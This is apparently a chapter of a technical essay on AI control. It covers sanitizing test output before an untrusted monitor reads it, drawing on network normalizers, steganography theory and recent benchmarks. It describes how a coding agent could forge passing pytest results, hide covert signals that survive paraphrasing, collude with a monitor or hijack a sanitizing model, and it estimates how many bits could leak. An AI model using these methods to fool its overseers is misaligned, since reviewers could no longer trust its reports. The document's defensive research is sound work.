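Network engineers worked out much of this design for intrusion detection systems, which monitor network traffic for attacks. An attacker can evade such a system with traffic that it and the target computer interpret differently. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) gives the example of a sender who transmits different letters for the same positions in a message. Some computers keep the first letter received for a position and others keep a later one, and some packets may expire before they reach the target. The eight packets in the example could spell "root", "nice", "rice" or several other words, and the monitor can't reliably determine which one the target received.

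Their solution is a traffic normalizer, a device in the network path that resolves each ambiguity before the traffic reaches the monitor or the target. For the repeated letters, it could replace every later copy with the first. Program output contains similar ambiguities. On a terminal, a carriage return or cursor command lets later text overwrite earlier text, so a human auditor may see only the final version while a model reading the raw characters gets both versions.

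Handley and colleagues go through a packet's header field by field to find the ambiguities. For each field, they list the possible values and their meanings, how an attacker could exploit them, how the normalizer could respond, and how that response would affect legitimate traffic. The method produced more than 70 normalizations. They advise normalizing everything that a normalizer can handle correctly, even without a known attack, because the rule may stop an attack that the designer overlooked. For example, receivers ignore the padding at the end of a packet's options, so the normalizer sets it to zero.

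Some normalization rules damage legitimate traffic. Each packet carries a counter that limits how many routers it can pass through, and an attacker can set the counter so low that a packet passes the monitor but never reaches the target. The normalizer can raise low counters to a safe minimum, but this breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that maps a route by sending packets designed to expire along it. Handley and colleagues leave such choices to each site, but they warn that engineers tend to undervalue a protocol's original meaning and sacrifice it for short-term convenience. A defender who deletes durations from test reports also has to weigh the protection gained against the legitimate uses lost.

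Attackers can also target the normalizer itself. It has to hold the fragments of a split packet until they have all arrived, so an attacker can fill its memory with fragments of packets that never become complete. Handley and colleagues limit the memory and discard the oldest fragments first. Overloading the processor is less dangerous, because it delays traffic without letting an ambiguity through. Since the normalizer sits in the path of the traffic, it can also fail closed, meaning that it blocks what it can't handle, whereas an overloaded passive monitor misses traffic. But an attacker may exploit this blocking to cut off honest users.

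Test output is easier to sanitize than network traffic because the run has ended before the sanitizer starts. The sanitizer can examine the whole output and has no live connections to track. If the harness rejects patches whose output the sanitizer can't read, an agent that floods the sanitizer or feeds it nonsense mainly blocks its own patch.

The precedent is weaker for covert signals. Handley and colleagues wanted to keep an honest monitor from misreading traffic, and they regarded hidden channels in header fields as "not a normalizer task". They add that a normalizer can do little to stop secret communication if an attacker controls the machines at both ends of a connection. A monitor that colludes with the agent is such a case.

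### Minimal requisite fidelity

*Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* uses firewall wardens for the task that Handley and colleagues had left aside. A warden can determine the minimal requisite fidelity, the least that still serves the legitimate reader, more precisely in some media than in others.

Fisk and colleagues conclude that a warden can eliminate certain hidden channels with high assurance in structured carriers, such as network protocols. A protocol's specification defines what each field means and which variations have no meaning, so the warden can erase those variations completely. Images are unstructured carriers, because no specification defines which pictures mean the same thing. For these, a warden can add noise too faint for viewers to notice and hope that it destroys the hidden message. Noise would ruin network traffic, since changing one bit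 of an address sends the packet somewhere else.

Test output contains both structured data and free text. A test's status is structured, and one fixed word for each possible state tells the reader enough. The text of a log message has no such fixed set of states. No specification defines whether "retrying connection" and "connection lost, retrying" are equivalent, and the second may be the only sign that a connection failed. A fixed rule can delete such a message, keep it or match it against a list, but it can't reduce the message to its meaning.

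### Misread test results

Rebuilding a report requires a parser that reads the original correctly, and parsers for test logs are often wrong. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives coding agents real bug reports from 12 Python projects and runs each project's tests on their patches. It extracts the results from the text log with a separate parser for each project, and these parsers average 23 lines of code.

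Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, audited these parsers on two subsets of the benchmark. They found that 164 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 271 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified had errors in the list of tests that a correct patch must pass. After they repaired the parsers and corrected the lists, 64 patches that had counted as successes on Lite and 79 on Verified turned out to be wrong. OpenAI had earlier hired 93 professional developers to check the Verified tasks for unfair tests and vague bug reports, but a faulty parser is easy to miss in such a review.

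Many of the errors arose when the log entry for a test ran over two lines. In one task from the Django web framework, the first line held the test's name and the second held a description followed by "ok". The parser took the description, "Regression for #9362", as the name. In another Django task, the parser misread 55 tests. Such errors distort benchmark scores. In a sanitizer, the same bug would also let free text into a field meant only for names, and an agent that had written the test would have chosen that text. Matching names against the list of expected tests would catch the error, because the description would not be on the list and the real test name would be missing from the output.

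Parsers can also report passing tests as failures. *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark that covers setting up a project as well as fixing it, compared scripted scoring with an AI judge that could investigate for itself, and found that nearly a third of their disagreements came from faults in the scoring pipeline. For the search library Apache Lucene, a parser written for the output of one build tool, Maven, received the output of another, Gradle, and gave a score of zero to runs in which all 108 tests had passed. The judge found the true result in the test framework's structured report file. Where a framework offers such a file, a sanitizer should read it rather than the console output.

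These failures are hard to notice because the scoring program finishes and reports a plausible number. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026), on the evaluation of models that classify security logs, concludes that the only way to find them is to compare the raw output with the format the parser was written for, which evaluators don't normally do. Making the matching more lenient is a risky fix because it may assign a wrong answer to the right category. To find such failures in a monitor's input, someone would have to compare samples of raw and sanitized output regularly. An untrusted monitor can't do this because it must not see the raw output.

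A defender can test a sanitizer without knowing the correct output by altering a saved log and comparing the sanitized reports from before and after. The report should stay exactly the same if the defender reorders the results, changes the paths or adds colour codes, but should change in exactly one place if the defender turns one pass into a failure.

### Forged test results

Genuine logs are hard to parse, and an agent may also fake one. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies agents whose submissions run under pytest, the most common test framework for Python. Pytest executes the submitted code and loads submitted configuration files, so a submission can produce a false pass. It can end the run early with an exit code that indicates success, change how pytest reports failures, or return an object programmed to count as equal to any expected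 answer.

The experimenters also built a stricter evaluator that does not use pytest. It loads the submission in a separate process, calls the required function directly on the test inputs, converts each returned value to a normalized string and compares that with the expected string. All three tricks fail because a run that ends early returns no value, the evaluator never loads the configuration files, and a string comparison does not use the object's own definition of equality. This works for tasks that consist of one function with known answers. The date library's tests may need temporary files, a simulated clock or several calls in a row, and rewriting them as input-output pairs would take considerable work.

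A monitor is unlikely to spot a forgery on its own. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one careful change to each of 115 records of coding agents' work, such as reporting a failed test as passed. Of three AI models, the one best at telling altered records from untouched ones marked 49% of the former and 5% of the latter as altered. The researchers also made the harness, the program that runs the agent and keeps the record, write false entries during the run. Its cryptographic seal still verified in all 28 cases, because a seal shows only that nobody changed the record afterwards.

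Dai and colleagues got much better results in another experiment by using a second source of information, a separate log of each test process's exit code kept outside the harness. In this experiment, a program changed failing test output to passing output before it reached the model or the record. The exit codes revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide and raised no false alarms in 14 control runs.

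In that experiment, the test process reported its results correctly and the falsification came later. But a patch runs inside the test process, so it can falsify the exit code itself, as the early exit in the pytest study does. The exit code is still worth checking, but together with other evidence that the patch would also have to falsify, such as a result for every expected test.

Some common log-parsing rules make forgery easier. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which collects programming tasks in many languages, has a language model write a parser for each project from sample logs. The model is told to ignore unrelated lines and, if a test appears more than once, to keep the last status. Those rules are reasonable for untampered logs in which a framework retries a test. But the parsers read everything the process printed, so the code under test could print a line that looks like a result and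 replaces the real one. A sanitizer that finds two different results for one test should report a conflict and leave the choice to someone who can investigate.

### A procedure for test output

The following procedure combines these precautions. It assumes that the harness has already run the tests in a deterministic environment, with the test framework in a separate process from the patched code where the project allows it.

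1. **Fix the expectations.** Before applying the patch, record the names of the tests, the functions in the project and the log messages in its source code. Use the original test files and framework settings, whatever the patch contains.
2. **Limit the input.** Set a maximum size for the raw output and treat anything larger as unreadable.
3. **Clean the characters.** Decode the text under one fixed encoding and reject invalid sequences. Convert the text to one of Unicode's standard normal forms, so that an accented letter has the same code however the program wrote it. Give all line endings one form, and remove terminal commands, invisible characters and other control characters. Do all this before parsing, because some normal forms turn unusual characters into ordinary punctuation that a parser may treat as structure.
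4. **Parse the results.** Read the framework's structured report if there is one. Give each expected test exactly one status: passed, failed, skipped or not run. An unknown name, a repeated test with conflicting results or an unfamiliar status makes the report unreadable.
5. **Cross-check.** Count the results and compare them with the stated totals and with the exit code that the operating system recorded.
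6. **Reduce the errors.** For each failure, keep the type of error if it belongs to the programming language's standard set, and the innermost function from the stack trace if it existed before the patch. Otherwise write "other error" or "new code". Drop the message, the path and the line number.
7. **Reduce the logs.** If a line matches a message in the original source code, replace it with that message's number in the list and drop any values filled in at run time. For all other lines, report only whether there were any at each severity level.
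8. **Write the report.** Sort the tests by name and use one fixed layout. Apply length limits to each test separately, since a limit on the whole report would let one noisy test push another's failure past the cutoff.
9. **Fail closed.** If any step fails, send the monitor a single fixed sentence saying that the output was unreadable, keep the raw output for a trusted investigator, and do not accept the patch.

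The sentence in the last step should not give the reason, because an agent that could trigger any of ten error messages could send about 3 bits by choosing which one to trigger.

The Unicode conversion in step 3 is not enough. Normal forms do not merge look-alike letters from different alphabets, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a", and the standard forms leave many invisible characters in place. Printing names from the harness's own list avoids both problems because no character from the run reaches the monitor. Removing characters can also join the pieces of a forbidden sequence, so the program should repeat the cleaning until nothing changes.

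Mature tools still make mistakes at this level. Insta once removed carriage returns because it took them for indentation, and one version mistook rows of equals signs in ordinary test output for the markers that the version-control program Git inserts when two edits clash. It had no option to strip colour codes and cursor commands until version 1.48.0. Probably nobody was trying to trigger these bugs, whereas an agent looking for a gap in the sanitizer would try stranger inputs.

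For the 40-test run, suppose that the second failing test is called `test_year_boundary`, that both failing functions existed before the patch, and that the warning about the zone table is message 12 in the original source. The monitor would receive something like this:

```
tests    40 expected, 38 passed, 2 failed
failed   test_negative_offset    ValueError in to_utc
failed   test_year_boundary      ValueError in parse_date
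logs     known messages: 12
         new messages: info
```

The fixed form leaves out the process number, run identifier, temporary paths and durations. It also leaves out the exit code, which on Linux can take 256 values and so carry up to 8 bits, because a code that contradicted the results would have made the whole report unreadable. It omits the 38 passing tests because the monitor already has the list of test names.

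Message 12 stays because its wording existed before the patch. The monitor can look it up and learn that the zone table was missing, so the sandbox, rather than the patch, may have caused the failures. The agent can't change the message's wording, but it can still decide whether its code triggers the message.

The report omits the text "offset out of range: -1500". The monitor can find the message's wording by reading `to_utc`, but the value −1500 is not in the report. The value may be in the test's source code, or the patch may have computed it wrongly, in which case the monitor has lost the best clue to the bug. The new log lines lose even more, because the report keeps only their severity. A defender could add rules for numbers and common phrases, but each rule would cover only messages that someone had foreseen. Rewording an unfamiliar message requires a reader that understands it.

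## Having a trusted model paraphrase or summarize the results

A trusted model can read a message that no rule anticipated and restate it. For the error "offset out of range: -1500", it could do so in three ways:

- A paraphrase keeps the content and changes the words: "The offset of -1500 lies outside the permitted range."
- A summary keeps less of the content: "The code rejected an offset."
- An extraction answers questions that the defender fixed in advance, such as "Did the code reject an input?", and discards everything else.

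Unlike a fixed rule, a paraphrase can keep the meaning of an unfamiliar log line while removing the agent's choice of words, tone and sentence order. A summary also removes much of the agent's choice of minor details, because it omits most of them. Extraction removes the most and limits how much information the agent can still pass to the monitor. For example, ten yes-or-no answers carry at most 10 bits. Paraphrases and summaries written in free prose have no useful limit of this kind, because their wording still depends on the raw text in ways that nobody can list.

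Execution output is harder to paraphrase than an essay because so much of it has to stay exact. If a paraphrase changes line 88 to line 90, or `to_utc` to `to_local`, the monitor will look in the wrong place. But the agent can often choose these exact details. A number that its code can set to any of 10,000 values carries about 13 bits of information, and a faithful paraphrase preserves all of them. Rounding the number removes some of those bits but may also remove the clue to a bug. Handling exact values with fixed rules and having the trusted model paraphrase only the prose is therefore safer.

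### How much information survives a paraphrase

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, made an early attempt to measure how well paraphrasing removes hidden information. They were concerned that a model might hide steps of its reasoning in ordinary-looking text. In their test, a sending program answered a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo then paraphrased the answer, and a receiving program tried to recover the string. They designed the hiding methods themselves and let the programs call language models, including GPT-4. They expected these methods to be stronger than anything a model of that time would devise.

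Suppose that the string has *n* bits and the receiver recovers it perfectly in a fraction *f* of the answers. If every other attempt yields nothing, the number of bits that get through per answer is

*C* = *n* − *f* log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *f*)),

which is roughly *fn* for long strings. A 30-bit string that the receiver recovers from one answer in 20 gives about 1.2 bits. The formula underestimates the capacity because it ignores partly recovered strings, although two other ways of estimating it gave similar results.

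Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer. Only the hiding methods that most damaged answer quality got more than 1 bit through. Roger and Greenblatt concluded that it would be very hard to hide more than 3 bits per kilobyte from a paraphraser that knows the question and keeps only what is relevant to it, if an evaluator also penalizes odd-looking answers. Paraphrasing barely affected quality on mathematics questions, but on general instructions it made GPT-4 about 8% less likely to prefer the answer over a reference answer.

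At 3 bits per kilobyte, a model could hide very little reasoning. The same rate is less reassuring for a monitor, since a 4-kilobyte test log could carry 12 bits. The rate is also an average, and messages can get through unevenly. If the paraphraser and the receiver each spot an *n*-bit message with probability *q*, independently of each other, the message survives only when the receiver spots it and the paraphraser misses it, so about *nq*(1 − *q*) bits survive on average. For 30 bits and *q* = 0.9, the average is 2.7 bits, but the whole message gets through in 9% of answers and none of it in the rest.

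These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models are long obsolete and Roger and Greenblatt didn't test code, which they expected to be harder to paraphrase. A paraphraser may identify the order of two function calls as a possible hidden message but be unable to tell whether swapping them would break the program. It may also identify a large prime number as a possible hiding place for information but be unable to generate another one. Roger and Greenblatt also excluded attacks on a particular paraphraser's weaknesses, such as hijacking it, because a defender could train the paraphraser to resist them.

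### Ordinary and aggressive paraphrasers

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside another message. They trained a model to write summaries of loan applications and, in separate runs, to predict from a summary whether the lender would accept the applicant. In this artificial data, the applicant's nationality determined the decision. Predictions based on finances alone were right only about 70% of the time. The summaries never mentioned nationality openly, but the model had learned to signal it and used the signal to predict every decision correctly.

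The researchers tested six signals, two each in the formatting, wording and meaning of the summaries. For each signal, they had the untrained version of the same model paraphrase 1,000 summaries. They used an ordinary prompt, with instructions to keep all the details and standardize the style, and an aggressive prompt, with instructions to disrupt every possible hidden channel while preserving the content. To measure damage, they had a model compare 100 originals per signal with their paraphrases and judge whether the content was intact.

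| Signal | Correct predictions after ordinary paraphrase | Correct predictions after aggressive paraphrase | Content intact, ordinary | Content intact, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting A | 100% | 61% | 98% | 88% |
| Formatting B | 96% | 74% | 96% | 88% |
| Wording A | 84% | 38% | 95% | 76% |
| Wording B | 50% | 52% | 100% | 84% |
| Meaning A | 100% | 95% | 97% | 81% |
| Meaning B | 100% | 100% | 94% | 86% |

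The ordinary paraphraser removed only one signal completely. The aggressive one disrupted all four signals carried by formatting and wording, but it damaged the content of 16% of the summaries. Neither had much effect on the signals carried by meaning, for reasons covered in the next section. The receiver was trained only on the original summaries, so one also trained on paraphrased summaries might recover more.

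Some of the paraphrasing errors would matter in a test report. The aggressive paraphraser turned an exact sum of $11,457 into "more than $11,000" and 12 years into "a decade and a half". It kept the figure of $18,742 but changed annual expenses to monthly ones, which made them 12 times as large. It also added claims that were not in the original.

These errors biased decisions toward acceptance. Anwar and colleagues gave 2,000 summaries without any signal to a model that had learned to judge applications from their finances. Aggressive paraphrasing lowered its overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%, but its accuracy fell from 67% to 59% on applications it should have rejected and rose from 71% to 74% on those it should have accepted. Vague wording had hidden high expenses and other bad signs. If a summary of test results hid bad signs in the same way, a monitor would approve more harmful patches,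 and its average accuracy would barely change.

Anwar and colleagues also propose a way to test whether a paraphraser works. They give the same text to the suspected receiver and to a sentinel, a trusted reader of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Let *I*_rec be the improvement in the receiver's decisions when it sees the text and *I*_sen the improvement in the sentinel's. The steganographic gap is

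Δ = *I*_rec − *I*_sen.

If a paraphrase removes the signal, the gap should fall to zero. Under the aggressive paraphraser, the gap for the two formatting signals fell from 52 and 34 percentage points to 13 and 8. For the two signals carried by meaning, it went from 48 to 42 and from 28 to 30. The test has two weaknesses. A receiver could deliberately do badly, and the defender must know which decision the signal is meant to influence. With a monitor, the defender knows that the decision is whether to approve the patch.

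In another experiment, a small paraphraser was trained to reduce the gap without changing the receiver's answers. It succeeded largely by making the hidden content readable to the sentinel. A defender could use such a rewrite to investigate a suspected signal but should not forward it to the monitor, which could still read the hidden message.

Anwar and colleagues planted every signal through training, and they caution that signals arising on their own may be easier to destroy. Their results show that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail against a real agent.

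### Removing hijacking text

Removing prompt injections is a different task for a sanitizing model, because the hostile text is often recognizable. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a model that cleans the output of software tools before an AI assistant reads it. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which assistants handle email, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace chat while attackers plant instructions in the data.

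The sanitizing model needs no special training. It receives the user's request, the tool's output, and an instruction to remove any injection that asks for something unrelated to the request. It returns a short explanation, a yes-or-no judgment of whether the output was safe, and the cleaned text in its original format.

With GPT-4o as the assistant, attacks succeeded 58% of the time without a defence and never with the sanitizer. In a separate count of its judgments, the sanitizer caught 99.53% of attacks and had no false positives. With the sanitizer, the assistant completed 69% of tasks under attack instead of 50%, but its task success without an attack fell from 83% to 74%. A more detailed table in the same paper gives 68% instead of 74%.

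Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks where results without an attack had become worse. They attributed seven to mistakes by the assistant and two to the sanitizer deleting information that the task needed. Evidently, a sanitizer can harm honest output even when its count of false positives is zero.

The researchers argue that current benchmarks are too easy and sometimes measure the wrong thing, so they do not regard the near-perfect score as proof of security. Many of the planted instructions use fixed phrases or conspicuous tags. In AgentDojo, some injections overwrite information the assistant needs, such as the amount of a bill, which makes the task impossible even if the assistant ignores the attack. After the researchers fixed such faults, an undefended assistant's task success under attack rose from 61% to 72%. Agent Security Bench inserted the attacker's tools into the assistant's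 selection and counted their use as a successful attack. When the assistant could choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues then built stronger attacks and tried them on AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks. The standard attacks never got past the sanitizer. Injections disguised as trustworthy background data brought the success rate to 12.5%. An attacking model that revised its text over ten rounds, using feedback from the defence, raised the total to 30%. A rival defence that detects and removes suspicious passages let through a total of 75.5%. They think their sanitizer did better because it rewrites the output.

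An agent under review would normally have fewer attempts than that attacker, as long as the harness prevents it from seeing the sanitized text or querying the sanitizing model. But this sanitizer would do little against covert signals, because it is instructed to remove injections and return the rest of the output in the same format.

### Extraction, selective rewriting and fixed rules

Result parsing is a form of extraction. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, ask a model before a tool runs what data it expects, what format the data should have, and what limits the values should satisfy. An age, for example, might have to be a number from 0 to 120. After the tool runs, the model extracts only the data that fits this description. For long texts such as emails, they also show the text to the model and check whether it tries to use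 a tool. If it does, the model removes the passage that prompted it.

Result parsing with this further check almost eliminated successful attacks, but it also greatly reduced performance on legitimate tasks. Qwen3-32b completed 84% of tasks without a defence and only 45% with both result parsing and the check. A false value still gets through if it is in the expected format. Yu and colleagues give the example of an injected email address that replaces a doctor's real one. Similarly, a forged "passed" has the format that a sanitizer of test results is built to accept.

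CausalArmor, a system that Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, developed, tries to avoid such costs by rewriting text only when it seems to have taken control. Before an assistant takes a risky action *Y* in context *C*, a small model estimates how much each part *X* of the context contributed to that choice:

Δ*X* = log *P*(*Y* | *C*) − log *P*(*Y* | *C* without *X*).

If text from a tool contributed more to the assistant's choice than the user's request did, a second model rewrites that text. The system also deletes the reasoning the assistant produced after reading the original text, since it may already reflect a hostile instruction, and makes the assistant choose again.

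This test would transfer poorly to a monitor. CausalArmor would probably flag honest output as well, because a monitor's verdict should depend on the test results, whereas an assistant's actions should follow mainly from the user's request. Covert signals would also pass unchanged in any text it did not flag. Kim and colleagues warn that attackers may spread their influence over several pieces of text, and advise against relying on CausalArmor alone.

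*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) describes a system of the same name that sanitizes text with fixed rules instead of a model. The rules remove forged conversation turns, passages that address the assistant about its task, and claims that someone's payment details have changed. The system keeps the removed text as evidence. Separate rules check where each action would go. An email address is generally acceptable if the user named it or it came from a structured field such as "sender", but not if it appeared only in the body of a message. A model judges some of the actions that these rules refuse, but it can't approve one whose destination appears in the removed text.

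| Defence | Test | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Tasks completed when there is no attack, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-output sanitizer | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 58%, 0% | 83%, 74% |
| Result parsing with tool check | AgentDojo, qwen3-32b | 30%, 0.1% | 84%, 45% |
| CausalArmor | DoomArena, Gemini 3 Pro | 89%, 4% | 74%, 71% |
| SPILLWAY | AgentDojo, average of three models | 31%, 0% | 54%, 52% |

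The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the models and tests differ. DoomArena, for example, uses an attacker that reads the conversation and adapts to it. SPILLWAY also has an advantage on AgentDojo because some of SPILLWAY's rules match the benchmark's standard injection template. On two further sets of 144 attacks that were not used to write the rules, 1.4% and 0% succeeded. An attacker that had learned by trial and error succeeded 0.6% of the time, but it could not adapt to SPILLWAY.

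The rules also add little overhead. In one comparison, SPILLWAY added less than one model call and half a second per task, whereas three model-based defences added between 2.2 and 13.6 calls. For a test harness, SPILLWAY's most useful idea is to trust a value according to the field it came from, which is another reason to prefer the framework's structured report to printed text.

### When the sanitizing model is hijacked, mistaken or too weak

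A sanitizing model has to read the raw output, so an injection can hijack it just as it can hijack a monitor. One defense is to give the sanitizing model no tools, so that even if hijacked it cannot change files or approve the patch itself. Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe earlier systems in which a quarantined model with restricted powers reads untrusted text and a privileged model deals with the user. A hijacked sanitizing model without tools can still write a false summary, however, and that may be enough to mislead the monitor.

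A fixed output format limits the false claims a summary can contain. The AgentDojo sanitizer's three-field format is too loose for this because one field can hold any text. Making the summarizing model choose from a list is stricter, but Pandey and Bhujang's experiments with forged log endings showed that it is still not safe. The harness should therefore report the pass and failure counts itself, so that the model's mistakes cannot alter them.

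Applying fixed rules before the model reads anything also helps. When Lim and colleagues switched off SPILLWAY's sanitizer, the judging model approved a payment to the attacker's account for the request "pay the bill". With the sanitizer on, it removed the text containing the account number, so the system never queried the model about that number.

Even an honest model can invent or omit facts, as the loan summaries show. A program can catch some of these errors by comparing the summary with the raw text. It can require every number and function name in the summary to appear in the original, and every failed test to appear in the summary. This would catch 12 years becoming "a decade and a half" if the program can read numbers written as words. It would miss the change from annual to monthly expenses, because the figure stayed the same. In the 40-test run, a model might describe −1500 as "1,500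 minutes" although the error message gives no unit. To catch either error, the program would have to check each number together with its label.

Another model could compare the summary's meaning with that of the raw text, as in Anwar and colleagues' test of content damage, but it would have to read the raw text and could be hijacked too. Their experiment measured damage but didn't test whether such a check makes summaries reliable enough for a monitor. Accuracy also conflicts with secrecy, because the agent may have chosen any detail that the check forces into the summary.

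A trusted model may also be too weak to understand the output. Roger and Greenblatt warned that paraphrasing could reduce quality too much if the best models in use became far stronger than the best model developers could trust to paraphrase. Result parsing gives some evidence that ability matters. When Yu and colleagues added the whole conversation as context, qwen3-32b's task success rose from 64% to 72%, but the weaker llama-3.1-70b's fell from 38% to 26%, apparently because the extra text confused it.

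A weak trusted model should be allowed to answer "cannot tell" instead of guessing. An agent could write obscure messages to trigger this answer, so the harness should respond by sending the raw output to a trusted investigator. If a stronger untrusted model were used instead, it could add its own signals to the text it writes for the monitor.

Choosing a trusted model from a different family than the agent may also be wise. In one of Anwar and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 extracted more information than GPT-5 from messages in a cipher that another copy of GPT-4.1 had learned. They suggest that related models may share habits that help them decode each other's text, though stricter safeguards in GPT-5 could also explain the difference. If the paraphraser shares such habits with the agent, it might preserve a signal without detecting it.

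### A summary of the 40-test run

For the date library, the harness would first apply the fixed rules from the previous section and report the results itself. It would give the trusted model only the text those rules could not handle. Suppose that text is "offset out of range: -1500" from the first failure, "year 10000 not supported" from the second, and one new log line, "offset cache rebuilt, 3 entries".

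The model picks a cause for each failure from a list of eight and writes a short note without numbers or names from the code. The harness checks whether the number in each error message also appears in the original test file. The monitor would then receive something like this:

```
From the harness
  tests    40 expected, 38 passed, 2 failed
  logs     known messages: 12
           new messages: info

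test_negative_offset    ValueError in to_utc
  cause    value out of range
  number   not in the test file
  note     The code rejected a time-zone offset.

test_year_boundary      ValueError in parse_date
  cause    value out of range
  number   in the test file
  note     The code does not accept this year.

New log line
  note     Reports an update to stored offsets.
```

The line "not in the test file" restores part of the clue that the fixed rules lost, without showing the monitor the number −1500. The clue is not conclusive, because the test could have calculated the value from other numbers.

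Apart from the fields that the fixed rules had already removed, the summary drops the following:

| Dropped | What the monitor loses |
|---|---|
| The exact wording of the errors and the new log line | Any hint that the trusted model did not recognise |
| The numbers −1500, 10000 and 3 | The size of the rejected values and of the cache |
| Most of both stack traces, including line 88 | The path through the code that led to each failure |

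Each failure has eight possible causes and three possible answers about the number (in the file, not in the file, or no number), so the two failures together allow 24 × 24 combinations, or about 9 bits. The notes have no comparable limit, because their wording may still depend on the agent's wording. A defender who needs a firm limit can leave out the notes, but the monitor would then learn nothing about the new log line beyond its severity.

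## Why accurate results can still carry a signal

If the defender leaves out the trusted model's notes, everything the monitor reads about the 40-test run is accurate and in the defender's own words. That text still shows which two tests failed. The agent wrote the code that failed them, so it could have made two other tests fail, or none.

The argument that no useful sanitizer can prevent this has three premises:

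1. The monitor needs results that depend on how the code behaves.
2. The agent chose the code, and therefore how it behaves.
3. A useful sanitizer keeps the differences in behaviour that the monitor needs.

Some differences chosen by the agent therefore reach the monitor, so the agent keeps some influence over what the monitor reads. That influence may be small, and the agent may never use it.

Other systems that exist to reveal something have the same limitation. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) gives the examples of an election, which must publish a total that depends on secret votes, and a password checker, which rules out one possible password each time it rejects a guess.

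### Signals in meaning

Craver (1998), in *On Public-Key Steganography in the Presence of an Active Warden*, studied prisoners who share no secret and whose warden can alter their messages. He combined a hidden channel with a "supraliminal" channel, whose contents the warden can see but cannot change. Anderson and Petitcolas give the example of a short story that encodes a message in the places it mentions and their order. A warden could reword every sentence, but he would have to rework the plot to change the places.

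A sanitizer can likewise reword the description of a test failure, but if it changes which test failed, it gives the monitor false evidence. Signals carried by meaning also survived aggressive paraphrasing in Anwar and colleagues' loan experiment, because the paraphraser had instructions to preserve the content.

A later paper, *Public key steganography*, criticises Craver for giving only heuristic arguments for security and for assuming that the sender can produce content with any meaning the message requires. That assumption is partly true for an agent that writes software. The agent can usually make a particular test fail, but only by putting a defect in the code.

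*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) explains why a hidden signal can survive only if the warden has limits. An unlimited warden could destroy the signal by replacing every message with an unrelated one of the same kind. A sanitizer that did this would send the monitor a report about some other patch.

The model therefore specifies which replacements the warden may make. The risk of misreading a hidden message then depends on how likely an unrelated innocent message is to be compatible with what the receiver gets. For a sanitizer with fixed rules, the highest such probability is δ, the share of honest patches that produce the most common report. If the sender and receiver share a secret key and repeat a hidden bit *n* times, the chance of misreading it is at most about δⁿ.

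If 95% of honest patches pass every test, 90 submissions would be enough to send one bit with less than a 1% chance of error, since 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 0.01. Hopper and colleagues call their general construction impractical, and the need for 90 submissions per bit supports that. But the construction proves that a signal can survive a limited warden even when the messages are computationally indistinguishable from innocent ones.

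### Counting the possible reports

To calculate the residual capacity, fix the tests and the sanitizer, and let *N* be the number of different sanitized outputs that the agent could cause by submitting one patch or another. The formula for groups of equivalent outputs applies here too:

*R* = log₂ *N* bits.

An output with *N* possible values can reveal at most log₂ *N* bits about its input. *Model Counting Modulo Theories*, a 2015 thesis, proves this by showing that the information revealed cannot exceed the entropy of the output, which is itself at most log₂ *N*. The output reveals the full log₂ *N* bits only if the input completely determines it and all *N* values are equally likely.

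Averaging the number of bits a program leaks is less safe than counting its possible outputs, as Smith shows by comparing two programs that handle a secret number. With a 64-bit secret, the first program leaks about 8.2 bits on average, because it prints the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8 and prints 1 otherwise. The second always prints the last 9 bits, so it leaks more on average. But the first program reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while an observer of the second has only a one in 2⁵⁵ chance of guessing it. Counting outputs correctly ranks the first program as worse, with a capacity of about 61 bits compared with 9 for the second.

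The number of possible reports also limits how much a report can help a monitor guess the agent's message. Mestel (2019) shows in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* that the capacity of a deterministic system, measured by the improvement in a single guess, is exactly the logarithm of the number of outputs the observer could see. A report with *N* possible forms therefore multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most *N*. With 821 possible reports, the chance of guessing a random 20-bit message rises from about one in a million to at most 0.08%. Even two possible reports can raise the chance of guessing a yes-or-no message from 50% to 100%.

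For the 40-test run, the count depends on what the sanitizer lets through:

| What the monitor sees | Possible outputs | Residual capacity |
|---|---|---|
| The 32-character run identifier, if the patch can set it | 2¹²⁸ | 128 bits |
| Pass or fail for each test | 2⁴⁰ | 40 bits |
| Pass or fail for each test, with at most two failures | 821 | 9.7 bits |
| The same, plus one of 16 error classes for each failure | 200,321 | 17.6 bits |
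| Only the number of failures, from 0 to 40 | 41 | 5.4 bits |
| Only whether all the tests passed | 2 | 1 bit |

If the harness rejects any patch with more than two failures before the monitor sees it, 821 pass/fail patterns are possible, of which one has no failures, 40 have one and 780 have two. Each failure can have any of 16 error classes, which gives 1 + (40 × 16) + (780 × 16²) = 200,321 possible reports. The error classes nearly double the capacity, from about 9.7 bits to 17.6, although each looks like a minor detail.

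A sanitizer that fails closed adds one more possible output, a fixed message that the results were unreadable. This hardly matters when there are already 200,321 possible reports, but it raises the capacity of a single verdict from 1 bit to about 1.6 bits. The harness can avoid the increase by rejecting the patch without telling the monitor.

### Repeated submissions

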